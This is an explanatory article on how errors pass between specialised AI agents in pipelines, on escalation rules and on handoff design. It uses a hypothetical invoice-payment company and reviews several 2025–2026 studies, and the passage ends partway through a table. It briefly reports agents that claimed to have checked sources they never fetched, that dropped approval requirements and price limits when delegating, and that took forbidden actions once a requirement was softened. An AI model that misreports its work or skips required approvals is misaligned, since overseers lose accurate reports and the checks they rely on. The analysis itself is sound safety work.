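# Escalation and failure propagation in pipelines of specialised AI agents

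## Pipelines in which agents analyse, assess risk and act

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task with instructions and tools, so it can look up a record, run a program or send a payment as well as write text. Organisations have begun to split larger jobs among several agents with narrow roles. One agent analyses a case, another assesses the risk of the proposed action, and another acts. Many designs add conditional escalation, a rule that sends a case to a further reviewer, often a person, if its risk exceeds some threshold, and lets other cases proceed without further review. This saves human attention for the few cases that seem to need it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, lists a version of this rule among its controls, in which automated policy handles low-risk,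 reversible actions and people still review irreversible or high-impact ones. The rule may not make a pipeline safe, because an early error can pass through the analysis and risk assessment without ever looking risky, and so reach the agent that acts.

### Agents, stages and orchestrators

Researchers define "agent" differently. Reid and colleagues reserve the word for a system with a loop, in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. Others also count a single call to a model, with one prompt in and one text out. The wider sense is more useful here because some of the published experiments use it, but it means that readers of any "multi-agent" result should check whether the agents could do anything except write.

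In a pipeline, agents work in stages, each using the output of an earlier one. A handoff transfers a task from one agent to the next, along with any accompanying information and permissions. The orchestrator is the program or agent that decides which agent works on what, and when. It may be a few lines of ordinary code or a language model.

Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* separates workflows, which follow "predefined code paths", from systems in which the model directs its own process. This difference matters for safety because, with a fixed sequence, an engineer can list every route a case can take and confirm that no payment skips the risk stage. The engineer can also put a gate between two stages, which is a check that corrects, blocks or diverts what passes. When a model chooses the route, the risk agent sees a case only if the orchestrator sends it there, so a missed check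 can come from bad routing as well as bad judgement. The earlier report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), adds that the specialised agents under an orchestrator generally do not see the whole task, so they are badly placed to notice that it has divided the work wrongly. Anthropic advises starting with the simplest arrangement that could work, and repeats this advice in *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026).

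Reid and colleagues concluded from consultations with industry in mid-2026 that firms rarely build systems of connected agents by design. Coding tools that send out worker agents were an exception. They also found tightly limited customer-facing systems that work in stages, where a router passes a query to a specialist, with often only one agent active at a time.

In a pipeline, an agent escalates a case by referring it to another reviewer instead of acting on it. The reviewer may have more authority than the agent, but the referral gives the agent no additional authority. This differs from privilege escalation in computer security, where a user or program obtains permissions that nobody granted it, and from escalation in the study of conflict, where each side answers the other with a stronger measure.

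### An invented example: a thousand invoices a day

A hypothetical company receives 1,000 supplier invoices a day, of which 1% are wrong. Some of these ten charge more than the contract allows, some are duplicates, and occasionally one is fraudulent. An analyst agent reads each invoice with its contract and summarises who is billing, for what, and whether the terms match. A risk agent reads the summary and scores the payment. A payment agent, the only one with access to the bank, pays if the score is below the threshold and otherwise refers the case to a clerk. An ordinary program runs the three agents in a fixed order.

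Overall accuracy is nearly useless as a measure of this pipeline. If the company paid all 1,000 invoices unread, it would be right 99% of the time but would pay all ten bad ones. Suppose the risk agent flags eight of the ten, along with 50 of the 990 sound invoices. The clerk then receives 58 cases, 50 of them false alarms, and the company pays two bad invoices that no person has looked at. If the clerk gets used to seeing mostly sound invoices and approves two of the eight bad ones, the company makes four wrong payments that day. These rates, like the company, are invented.

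Recent papers describe dividing financial work among specialised agents. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for capturing invoices, matching them against purchase orders, handling exceptions and detecting fraud before payment. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026) describes a payment system whose developers compared the handoffs its agents made with those they should have made. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems build other AI tools, includes the task of building a tool that flags supplier invoices for human review. The tool is scored on 60 invoices, and recall (the share of faulty invoices it flags) has the same weight as overall accuracy because a missed fault is the costly error in accounts payable.

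Human review is less common than the example might suggest. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a survey of automations on n8n, a platform for linking applications, found that designers mostly connect a model's output to actions without an explicit human step. The paper cautions, however, that workflow files cannot show how a model decides on real inputs. One workflow in the survey includes a reviewer, who can approve an invoice as paid, approve it as unpaid, or archive it.

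### A published pipeline: the incident-response study

Incident response is the work of finding out why a computer service has failed and restoring it. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) tested a pipeline for this work on one simulated incident, in which a login service starts failing on 45% of requests after version 2.4.0 is released. The right answer, fixed in advance, is to go back to version 2.3.0 and check the database connection settings.

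The pipeline has three agents. The first diagnoses the cause, the second plans a remedy from the diagnosis, and the third assesses the plan's risks. Each agent is a single call to the same model, TinyLlama, with its own prompt. TinyLlama has about one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. A coordinator written in ordinary code then assembles the three texts into a brief. For comparison, Drammeh gave the same model one prompt that asked for diagnosis, remedy and risks together. Each arrangement ran 116 times. The reported total of 348 trials also includes 116 simulations of a person reading dashboards, with timings based on practitioners' estimates.

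Drammeh scored the recommended actions with a measure he calls decision quality:

DQ = 0.40 × validity + 0.30 × specificity + 0.30 × correctness

Validity is the share of proposed actions that are technically feasible. Specificity is higher when actions include concrete details such as version numbers and commands. Correctness measures how many words of the known right answer appear in an action. A run counts as "actionable" if its DQ exceeds 0.5.

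| Mean result | One prompt | Three prompts in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Specificity | 0.007 | 0.557 |
| Correctness | 0.003 | 0.417 |
| Decision quality | 0.403 | 0.692 |
| Actionable runs | 2 of 115 (one outlier removed) | 116 of 116 |

The gap is large, but it is unclear how much of it comes from dividing the work. Both arrangements score 0.40 for validity, so a run becomes actionable once the other two parts add more than 0.10. The planner is told to give version numbers, which raise the specificity score, while the single agent is told only to give specific commands. In the prompts as Drammeh prints them, the risk assessor's context includes version 2.3.0, which the right answer requires, but the single agent's does not. A fairer test would give both arrangements the same facts and the same instructions about detail.

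The correctness score of 0.417 may understate how good the plans were, because it depends on word overlap with a reference answer. An instruction to roll the service back to version 2.3.0 is exactly right, but it shares only four of the reference answer's nine words. That 44% overlap earns 0.50, the grade the rubric describes as treating the symptom and missing the cause. The score may also overstate the plans' quality, since a plan can match the words and still be unsuitable. Drammeh acknowledges this, and that no human expert has yet checked the scores.

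He also found no variation in the pipeline's quality across its 116 runs, and argues that this would let a company promise its customers a consistent standard. But the runs all repeat one incident, with fixed prompts and a fixed random seed, so an operator can learn very little from their agreement about how the pipeline will handle a different incident.

### An assessment that triggers nothing

The risk assessor in this pipeline runs after the planner, and its text goes into the brief beside the plan. It cannot block an action, change one or send one to a person. Decision quality rates only the actions, so on the design as described, the assessor's text could not have affected the scores. Drammeh gives a rollback during peak traffic as an example of a plan that scores well but is wrong for the situation. The assessor's prompt mentions peak traffic, but if the assessor did warn of the danger,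 the experiment had no way to measure that.

In Reid and colleagues' 2026 report, a prevention control interrupts the path from a risky condition to a failure, and a recovery control detects a failure under way and limits the harm. A risk assessment written as a paragraph in a brief is not by itself either kind of safeguard. Their 2025 report, following the risk-management standard ISO 31000, separates analysing a risk from deciding whether it is acceptable or needs treatment. The assessor does only the analysis.

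In Drammeh's defence, he proposes decision support, with a person approving each action, and an operator who reads about peak traffic may well wait until the evening. But the safeguard is then the operator's decision, and the text helps to the extent that the operator reads it, can judge it and has the power to wait. A fluent but mistaken paragraph could equally reassure an operator who would otherwise have checked.

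*AgenticAITA* (2026) is a prototype for automated trading in which an analyst agent proposes a trade, a risk manager can reject it, and only an executor agent can affect anything outside the system. The risk manager is designed so that no argument from the analyst can override a failed check. In a live session, it rejected 3.5% of the proposals that reached it, which shows that the check has an effect but not whether the rejected trades were the bad ones. The risk manager also uses the analyst's stated confidence to set the size of each trade, so it depends in part on the agent it is supposed to check.

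Drammeh suggests that future deployments refer a case to a person when decision quality falls below 0.5. But the score includes overlap with the known right answer, which nobody has during a live incident. The rule would also have referred no cases in the experiment, because every run of the pipeline scored 0.692.

### The argument for conditional escalation

A referral rule needs a score that is available before the action and an agent that obeys the rule. The invoice company has both, and its managers might conclude that the pipeline is safe, meaning that the wrong payments it still makes are few and small enough for them to accept knowingly. That conclusion rests on five premises. Each can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a clerk who never makes a mistake can do nothing about an invoice that nobody referred.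 Most of the premises also concern what happens between agents, so testing each agent alone cannot show whether the pipeline is safe. Reid and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a collection of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe.

1. The risk agent receives a true account of the case. Suppose the contract sets a price of €10.50 per unit and the analyst reports it as €105. An invoice at €105 then appears to match, and the risk agent gives a low score that is perfectly reasonable on what it was told. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report has a similar invented case, in which a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K and a purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000.

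2. The risk agent's errors are independent of the analyst's. No account is true every time, so the risk agent must sometimes notice what the analyst missed. If each misses one bad invoice in five, and the misses are independent, both miss the same one only once in 25. If both are the same model and stumble over the same clause, the figure can be as high as one in five, and the second check has added nothing.

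3. The score tracks harm, and the threshold weighs the costs correctly. A score that mostly follows the size of the invoice will send large, honest bills to the clerk and let small frauds through. Even with a good score, someone has to compare the cost of a wrong payment with the cost of the clerk's time and of paying an honest supplier late.

4. Whoever receives a referred case can correct it, and does. The clerk needs the contract, enough time, the authority to stop the payment and a usable reason for the referral. *AppSci-Bench* accordingly includes a grade for whether the stated reason gives a reviewer enough detail to act on. The clerk may also be on holiday. The n8n survey's authors advise designers to plan for timeouts and missing replies as well as for approval and rejection, because if the system pays after a day of silence, the referral has only delayed the error.

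5. The acting agent does only what the check cleared. If the payment agent can change the bank details after the risk agent has scored the invoice, or takes a fresh instruction from some other agent, the score belongs to a payment the company never made.

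## Handoffs: what one agent passes to the next

The first premise of the argument is that the risk agent receives a true account of the case. In the invoice pipeline it receives a summary, and a summary leaves things out. Information theory puts an exact limit on what can survive. Let H be everything the analyst has read, M the message it writes from that material, and Y the fact that matters, such as whether the invoice is sound. If M carries nothing about Y except what came from H, then

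I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; H)

where I(Y; M) is the amount by which reading M reduces uncertainty about Y. This is the data processing inequality. The gap between the two sides is what the full file could still tell someone who has already read the message. Length is a poor guide to its size. One line may close it completely ("the invoice charges ten times the contract price"), while ten pages that omit the price clause leave it open, and no later agent can close it without going back to the file.

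Some information is lost before the analyst writes anything. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) traces these losses through the software around a model. That software may cut a document to fit a size limit before the model reads it, stop a worker agent before it finishes, or drop the older part of a conversation. A worker may also compute something useful and never pass it to the agent that writes the verdict. These losses are systematic because they depend on how the cutting rule fits the way the data is organised. If the software keeps only the first ten pages of every contract, and price amendments come at the end, it will lose the amendments every time.

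### What the risk agent needs

Suppose the invoice on which the analyst misread the contract price of €10.50 as €105 is for 40 units. The supplier bills €4,200, but the company owes only €420.

| What can cross the handoff | On this invoice | What the risk agent cannot check without it |
|---|---|---|
| The result | "Price matches contract; €4,200 due" | What the analyst concluded, so it must start again |
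| The original documents | The invoice and the contract | Whether the contract really says €105 |
| The goal and its limits | Pay on time, but nothing above €2,000 without a manager's approval | Whether a correct payment is also a permitted one |
| Stated uncertainty | The scan blurs the decimal point | Which part of the summary most needs a second look |
| Provenance (where each item came from and who changed it) | Price taken from page 14 of the 2024 contract | Whether the figure comes from the current contract or from the supplier's own email |
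| Permissions | The analyst may propose a payment but not approve one | Whether the request comes from an agent entitled to make it |

The contract would expose the analyst's mistake if the risk agent opened it, but current agents may not. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents built on recent models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked together on behalf of different people or organisations. They found no case of an agent checking a source to test another agent's factual claim. One lead agent took quoted website text from a colleague and filed its answer with the remark "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", without having fetched any of them. The researchers relied partly on automated tagging and may have missed exceptions. Their agents also worked across organisational boundaries,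 which the invoice company's do not. Still, a designer who attaches the contract and assumes the risk agent will consult it is relying on behaviour that the study did not find.

Uncertainty is hard to pass on for a different reason. Reid and colleagues list misstated confidence among the common faults of language models, so the risk agent may learn very little from "90% sure". "The decimal point on page 14 is blurred" is more useful, because the risk agent can check that page.

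A handoff can mention a requirement without presenting it as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic office tasks in which a reviewer correctly found a reason to stop, such as a missing security approval that was required before sending a document. A second model call wrote the handoff, and a third, which could not see the full policy, chose an action. When the handoff carried the reviewer's finding unchanged, the third call never took the forbidden action. When the handoff left the approval for the next agent to sort out, the requirement was no longer presented as binding in 76.7% of cases, and the third call took the forbidden action in 60.8%. Often the handoff still mentioned the missing approval, but as a formality to complete later.

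The same team then repaired 64 damaged handoffs by adding four items: the instruction to stop, the unmet condition, who could resolve it, and a safe alternative. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Leaving out only the instruction to stop gave a rate of 7.0%, while leaving out any other single item kept it at zero. For the invoice company, this suggests writing "do not pay until a manager approves" rather than "manager approval outstanding". The rates would not carry over, because the experimenters had told the acting agent to treat only an explicit stop as an obstacle. In their tests, an agent with more cautious instructions took fewer forbidden actions, even when given the damaged text.

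### Four ways to pass it on

An agent can hand over its work as free text, as a fixed set of fields, through a memory that several agents share, or as its full history. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, compared close relatives of all four. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 programming tasks, froze the files it was working on, and had a second agent finish the job. The second agent received the files alone, or the files with a complete log of the first agent's work, free-text notes, or notes with fixed fields. The files alone resemble shared storage that nobody has annotated. These are the results when both agents used the same model, Qwen:

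| What the second agent received | Median events (actions and tool results) | Prompt tokens | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 1.63 million | 46.4% |
| Files and full log | 41 | 811,000 | 52.5% |
| Files and free-text notes | 53 | 602,000 | 51.4% |
| Files and fixed-field notes | 55 | 660,000 | 50.8% |

Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write, and providers usually charge by them. The opening prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters with the full log and about 10,000 with the notes. The full log still used fewer tokens overall than the files alone, because the second agent did not have to rediscover what the first had tried. The notes used fewer tokens than the full log with Qwen, but more with Devstral. The gains in tasks solved were smaller and less certain than the token savings, and the gains from notes were not statistically significant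 for two of the three models.

Fixed fields did about as well as free text here. They did much better in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, where requirements lost their force in 97.2% of handoffs after repeated free compression and in 27.8% when the compression had to keep a set structure. The results probably differ because the fields had different purposes. A field protects an item that the designer knew would matter, such as an approval. It does less for a programmer's half-formed idea about a bug, because nobody could have planned a field for it. The extra work of using fixed fields is therefore mostly in designing them, and they lose whatever the designer did not foresee.

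With shared memory, the sender doesn't have to decide what each receiver needs, but one wrong entry can reach many agents, and each receiver has to know that something is there and look for it. In *AppSci-Bench*, the test of building AI tools, an orchestrator delegated coding to an agent that started a new conversation with each call but kept access to the files in their shared workspace. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had the exact name of a required data field and never passed it on. Among the tools for compliance review, those where this happened scored 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for the rest. The 9.9% is a lower bound because it covers only field names, which researchers can search for in the code.

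Passing the full history means no agent has to choose what to leave out, but every later agent has more to read. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested how much that choice harms performance, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. Agents given the rules in 300 characters nearly always won, while agents given nothing nearly always lost. Liu then compared a single agent that played eight rounds of a game with its whole history to a chain of eight agents that each played one round and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models did worse in the chain. GPT-6.1 Sol reached the goal in 57% of the later rounds in the chain, compared with 74% as a single agent.

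Two further chains located the loss. In one, each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds. In the other, each agent received only a 300-character note, but the writer of the note could read the complete record. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, the average scores out of five were 4.24 for the single agent, 4.29 for the chain with the full record, 3.47 for notes written from the full record, and 1.65 for ordinary notes. So

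4.24 − 1.65 = (4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65)

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Changing the agent caused no loss, summarising once caused a loss of 0.82, and summarising summaries caused a loss of 1.82, or 70% of the total. Asking for a structured ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open did not help (1.57). These ten games were selected because they were the worst. Across all 56 games, writing the notes from the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 lost.

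The loss almost disappeared in games that the model could solve within two rounds, because the note then only had to contain the answer. A single overcharged invoice is a similar case. A supplier that raises its price by 1% every month is harder to catch, since each month's analyst sees an unremarkable bill and has no reason to mention the price. Liu advises keeping the original record outside the agents' working context and writing each new summary from it. That would require some storage, and some reading for each summary.

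### What a format check can catch

Fixed fields have an advantage over prose because an ordinary program can test them. The company might require every handoff to contain a supplier number, a quantity, a unit price, a contract price and a total, with each price a positive amount in euros. If the analyst omits the contract price or writes "see attached" instead, the program rejects the message before it reaches the risk agent.

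With the misread contract, the message lists 40 units, a unit price of €105.00, a contract price of €105.00 and a total of €4,200.00. Every field is present, every value has the right type, and the total is correct for that unit price. The message passes because the check compares it with a description of what messages look like, not with the contract. To catch the error, the program needs data from outside the message, such as the purchasing department's price list or the supplier's previous invoices. Requiring a field can also introduce errors, because an analyst agent that cannot find the contract price may enter a guess, which then looks exactly like a price it has read.

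### MAST, a taxonomy of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed attempt to sort such failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts first read 150 traces, the full logs of individual runs, from five frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They named failures as they found them instead of using a fixed list of categories, and identified 14 failure modes in three groups. The team then applied the taxonomy to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, on tasks in programming, mathematics and general assistance.

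To test whether the definitions were clear, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces in rounds of five and revised the definitions after each round. They reported their agreement as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The final rounds averaged 0.88, which is high, but that average comes from very few traces and from people who had just resolved their disagreements with one another. A further round on two systems not used to build the taxonomy gave 0.79.

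OpenAI's o1 language model labelled the full set. It agreed with the human experts on 94% of labels, for a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, since most failure modes are absent from most traces. The model missed 23% of the failures that people had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported were ones people had not marked.

In the latest version of the paper, the failure modes add up to 44.2% of failures for system design, 32.35% for misalignment between agents and 23.5% for verification. These shares total 100%, so they describe the mix of failures found, not how often a run fails. System design failures include repeating finished steps (15.7%) and not recognising when to stop (12.4%). Verification failures cover stopping too early and checking badly or not at all.

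The largest failure mode in the second group, at 13.2%, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own action. This can happen with a single agent too, so the group's total is not a measure of bad handoffs. Three modes clearly concern what passes between agents: failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) and withholding information (0.85%). Together they make up less than a tenth of the failures. That share may be too low, because an annotator can spot withheld information only if the trace shows that the sender had it, and a bad handoff may appear later in the log as a failed check.

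Two of these modes occur together in one trace. A supervisor agent held a user's login details and delegated work to agents that each handled one application. The phone application's agent had login instructions that specified the username format, but it did not pass the format on, and the supervisor did not ask for it. The supervisor tried the wrong username several times, and the task failed. Cemri and colleagues argue that standard message formats would not fix such failures, since these agents already shared a framework and wrote to each other in plain language. The sender has to work out what information the receiver lacks. A required field for the username format would have worked in this case, but a designer would have had to think of it beforehand.

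### What annotated traces can show

Traces establish that a kind of failure occurs, but they are much weaker evidence of its cause. Cemri and colleagues point out that a fact may be missing because one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the software dropped it from the conversation. Annotators also disagree about causes. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three people marked the steps they thought had caused each failure, and all three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked. More than half were marked by only one person. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which uses a different taxonomy, three annotators chose the same set of categories in 280 of 536 cases. A cause becomes clearer when researchers change one thing and run the system again, as Liu did with the notes. Cemri's team did this on a small scale with ChatDev, a framework that imitates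 a software company. With the same model, clearer role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4%, and an extra check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%.

The shares also don't measure how common each failure is in deployed systems. The researchers chose the frameworks and tasks, and ran them mainly on models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, instead used 1,196 failures that developers had reported on GitHub, in systems with one agent or several. By their mapping, 63% were of types that MAST does not cover, many of them faults in tools, interfaces and infrastructure. All 14 MAST modes had a counterpart in their scheme, and MAST made finer distinctions about coordination, so MAST looks more incomplete than wrong. People report the failures they notice, so the GitHub figures are not rates for deployed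 systems either, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The reports also stop in August 2025.

Newer models still show these failures. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues examined, some agents filed a report before other agents had replied, and some described a document as "not provided" when an agent they had never contacted held it. Agents also dropped price ceilings and approval requirements when they delegated tasks. The researchers claim only that these failures occur, and give no general rates. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the MAST labels to agents that could consult a stronger model, which is also a handoff. On programming tasks, when something outside the agent decided when it should consult, a substantial share of the remaining failures occurred between the agents, especially when the agent ignored the advice it received.

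### One agent or several

If handoffs lose information, the company could give the whole job to one agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) argues for this using the data processing inequality. It also compares one agent with a group that has the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning. The single agent matched or beat the group on questions that require combining several facts, across several model families.

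Equal budgets matter because several agents usually consume more, and extra computation can improve answers on its own. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) puts the cost of a chain with L handoffs at roughly

(L + 1)x + 2mL

where x is the tokens each agent uses for its own work and m is the length of each message, counted twice because one agent writes it and another reads it. With two handoffs, 4,000 tokens per agent and 300-token messages, the invoice pipeline uses 13,200 tokens. The fair rival is one agent with 13,200 tokens to spend, on the same invoices. Unmatched tasks can mislead in either direction. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs, but mostly because the single agents had the more demanding tasks.

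The theoretical argument has a gap because the inequality concerns what an ideal reader could extract from a text. Real models often do worse as the text gets longer, a problem that a summary reduces. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) includes both effects in one model. For example, an agent might fail 12% of the time when it starts from a summary and 10% when it starts from the full history, and separate tests might show that the history's extra length accounts for 4 of those 10 points. The information missing from the summary then adds about 12 − 10 + 4 = 6 points of failure, while the shorter text removes 4, so splitting the task raises the failure rate by about 2 points. (The model uses logarithmic losses, which are close to failure rates when failures are rare.) With a much longer history, splitting the task could lower the failure rate instead.

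The best evidence for using several agents comes from large tasks that divide cleanly. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs and proves them correct. In one version, which splits the job into subgoals for different agents, extending a single run was better than starting a second, independent run until about 1,200 model calls. For agents working in sequence, that point came at about 22 calls. Proofs suit this division unusually well because a proof checker rejects a faulty piece regardless of what the handoff left out, but no such checker exists for the claim that an invoice matches its contract.

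Liu's results suggest that the number of agents matters less than what they receive, since a chain with the full record did as well as one agent. An invoice and its contract usually fit in a single prompt, so the company has little to gain from splitting the reading, and it could send both documents to the risk agent at modest cost. A better reason for the company to use separate agents, which none of these comparisons measured, is that the analyst reads documents written by outsiders, and with separate permissions it has no access to the bank.

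## Propagation: how an error persists, grows or is repaired

People often estimate a pipeline's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of its stages. If each of three stages is right 90% of the time, the estimate for the pipeline is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%. On this view, an error that enters at one handoff stays until the end, and each additional agent is another chance for error.

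The multiplication assumes that the stages err independently, so an invoice the analyst has read correctly is no easier or harder than average for the next agent. It also assumes that no stage corrects an error in its input, so one mistake makes the final result wrong.

Without independence, the pipeline could be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time. If the same tenth of the invoices, all badly scanned, cause all three stages to fail, the pipeline is right 90% of the time. If each stage fails on a different tenth, the failures add up to 30% and the pipeline is right 70% of the time. Overlapping errors improve accuracy here because every stage has to be right. But they are harmful when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes, which is why the second premise of the argument for conditional escalation requires independence.

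The other assumption matters more for a pipeline of checks. A later agent may notice that a total is wrong and correct it, or it may mistake a correct total for an error and change it.

### Repair and harm

Let e be the share of cases that are wrong when they reach a stage. The stage's repair rate, r, is the chance that it corrects a wrong input, and its harm rate, h, is the chance that it spoils a right one. The share of cases that are wrong afterwards is

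e′ = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)h

where e(1 − r) counts the old errors that survive and (1 − e)h counts the new ones. Setting r = 0 and h = 10% gives the original estimate again.

Suppose the invoice company adds two agents that each check and rewrite the analyst's summary before the risk agent sees it. The analyst gets 100 of the day's 1,000 summaries wrong, and each new agent has r = 30% and h = 5%. The first new agent corrects 30 of the 100 wrong summaries but spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, so 115 are now wrong.

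| Share of summaries that are wrong | With repair (r = 30%, h = 5%) | Without repair (r = 0, h = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| After the analyst | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| After the second stage | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| After the third stage | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| After very many stages | 14.3% | 100% |

The error rate stops changing when repairs and new errors balance, at er = (1 − e)h. Solving for e gives

h / (r + h) = 0.05 / 0.35 = 14.3%

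The error rate moves towards this level whether it starts above or below it. If the analyst were wrong 50% of the time, the same two agents would lower the error rate to 29.4%.

A stage therefore helps only if the error rate e it receives is above h / (r + h), or equivalently if r / h exceeds (1 − e) / e. When 10% of the inputs are wrong, the repair rate must be more than nine times the harm rate, and when 1% are wrong, more than 99 times. The two new agents' repair rate is only six times their harm rate, so they make a fairly good analyst's output worse. An extra agent that rewrites its input is most useful after an agent that makes many errors.

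The formula also shows that blaming the first agent can be misleading. About 125 summaries are wrong after the third stage, but only 49 of them have been wrong since the analyst wrote them. Later agents introduced the errors in the rest.

Assuming a constant r probably overestimates later repairs, because the errors that survive one check tend to be hard to see. Suppose half of the analyst's 100 errors are visible in the summary, and each later agent repairs 60% of the visible errors it receives. The other half, such as a misread contract price, look normal, and no agent repairs them. The second stage then repairs 30% of the original errors and leaves 70. Only 20 of these are visible, so the third stage repairs just 12 of the 70, or 17%. That leaves 58 of the original errors, compared with 49 if the repair rate had stayed at 30%.

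### What can happen to an error

The formula treats every case as right or wrong, but an error can persist, change form, grow or disappear. These outcomes differ in how visible the error is and how much it costs. The misread contract price can illustrate all four. Reading it as €105 would make the company pay €4,200 instead of €420.

The error persists if the next agent repeats the €105 in its own message. It changes form when the risk agent turns the false match into a low risk score. The wrong price no longer appears, so anyone who sees only the score has no reason to suspect an error.

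Amplification means the error grows. Suppose the pipeline saves €105 as the agreed price once the payment goes through, and later checks use that record. If the supplier sends the same bill every month, an overpayment of €3,780 becomes €45,360 over a year. Repair means an agent or person goes back to page 14 of the contract and restores the right price.

The formula counts persistence, transformation and amplification all as failures to repair, so a pipeline with a low error rate can still lose a great deal of money. Researchers may also use "amplification" to mean that one false statement becomes more extreme, or that a system with several agents fails more often than a single agent would.

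### Repair by role

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured repair and harm directly. In its pipeline, a planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answers it with the planner's answer in view, and a critic sees both answers and gives the final one. Barrak assigned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model (version 3.5 in the text, version 4 in the tables) to these roles in eight ways. The questions were 127 programming problems, 283 logic problems and 263 exam questions from the AGIEval collection.

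On the AGIEval questions, the planner's first answer was wrong 7% of the time with Gemini, 13% with Claude and 40% with GPT-4o. The choice of executor and critic also made a large difference. With GPT-4o as planner, the final error rate was 22.8% when GPT-4o also filled the other two roles, and 9.1% when Claude was the executor and Gemini the critic. The comparison cannot show whether Claude and Gemini did better because they are stronger models or because they make different mistakes.

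As executors, Claude has a reported repair rate of 10.01%, GPT-4o 2.28% and Gemini 1.27%. Barrak concludes that Gemini is a weak corrector. But these percentages match whole numbers of AGIEval cases, right and wrong together. For example, 79 repairs in 789 cases is 10.01%. They are therefore not the r of the formula, which is a share of wrong inputs only, and an executor that follows good planners has few errors to repair. The planners' average error rates allow a rough conversion:

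| Executor | Wrong answers received (estimate) | Repaired | Estimated r | Right answers received (estimate) | Spoiled | Estimated h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 161 | 79 | 49% | 628 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Gemini | 74 | 10 | 14% | 715 | 2 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 142 | 12 | 8% | 384 | 7 | 1.8% |

Gemini now comes out ahead of GPT-4o. Even these estimates don't compare the models fairly, because about two-thirds of the wrong answers that reached Claude came from GPT-4o, the weakest planner. Gemini never followed GPT-4o, and about half of the errors it received came from another Gemini, probably on harder questions. A repair rate depends on the pair of agents and the kind of task, so the company could not use Claude's 49% for invoices.

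The size of the differences still affects the final error rate. If an analyst is wrong 10% of the time, a second agent with Claude's estimated rates would reduce the error rate to 5.4%, while one with GPT-4o's would raise it to 10.8%.

Barrak also compared simple pipelines with "accountable" ones, which had structured handoffs and a record of each answer. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on the programming problems was 61.4% in the simple pipeline and 97.6% in the accountable one. Barrak attributes such gains to the structured handoffs, but Claude's first answers in the accountable pipelines, before any handoff, were right 96% of the time on average. The later stages can therefore have added only about 1.6 points, and most of the improvement must have another source, perhaps a different first prompt or a difference in how the software read the answers.

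One-letter answers limit what the study can show. If the executor changes a wrong B to a wrong D, the study counts neither repair nor harm. The executor also has all the facts and can answer the question afresh, whereas the risk agent at the invoice company has only the analyst's account unless it opens the contract.

### False claims in prose

Most handoffs are in prose, where an agent can soften, drop or exaggerate a false statement. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) followed individual claims through 500 chains of agents, half with two agents and half with three. The chains covered ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and everything the earlier agents had written, then wrote a new version. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct.

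The researchers split each of the 1,250 responses into claims, compared the claims with reference facts and had a language model judge them. The combined hallucination score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of a response lacks factual support. The score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains.

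The team also matched claims between consecutive versions and classified what had happened to them:

| What happened to the claim | Share of transitions |
|---|---|
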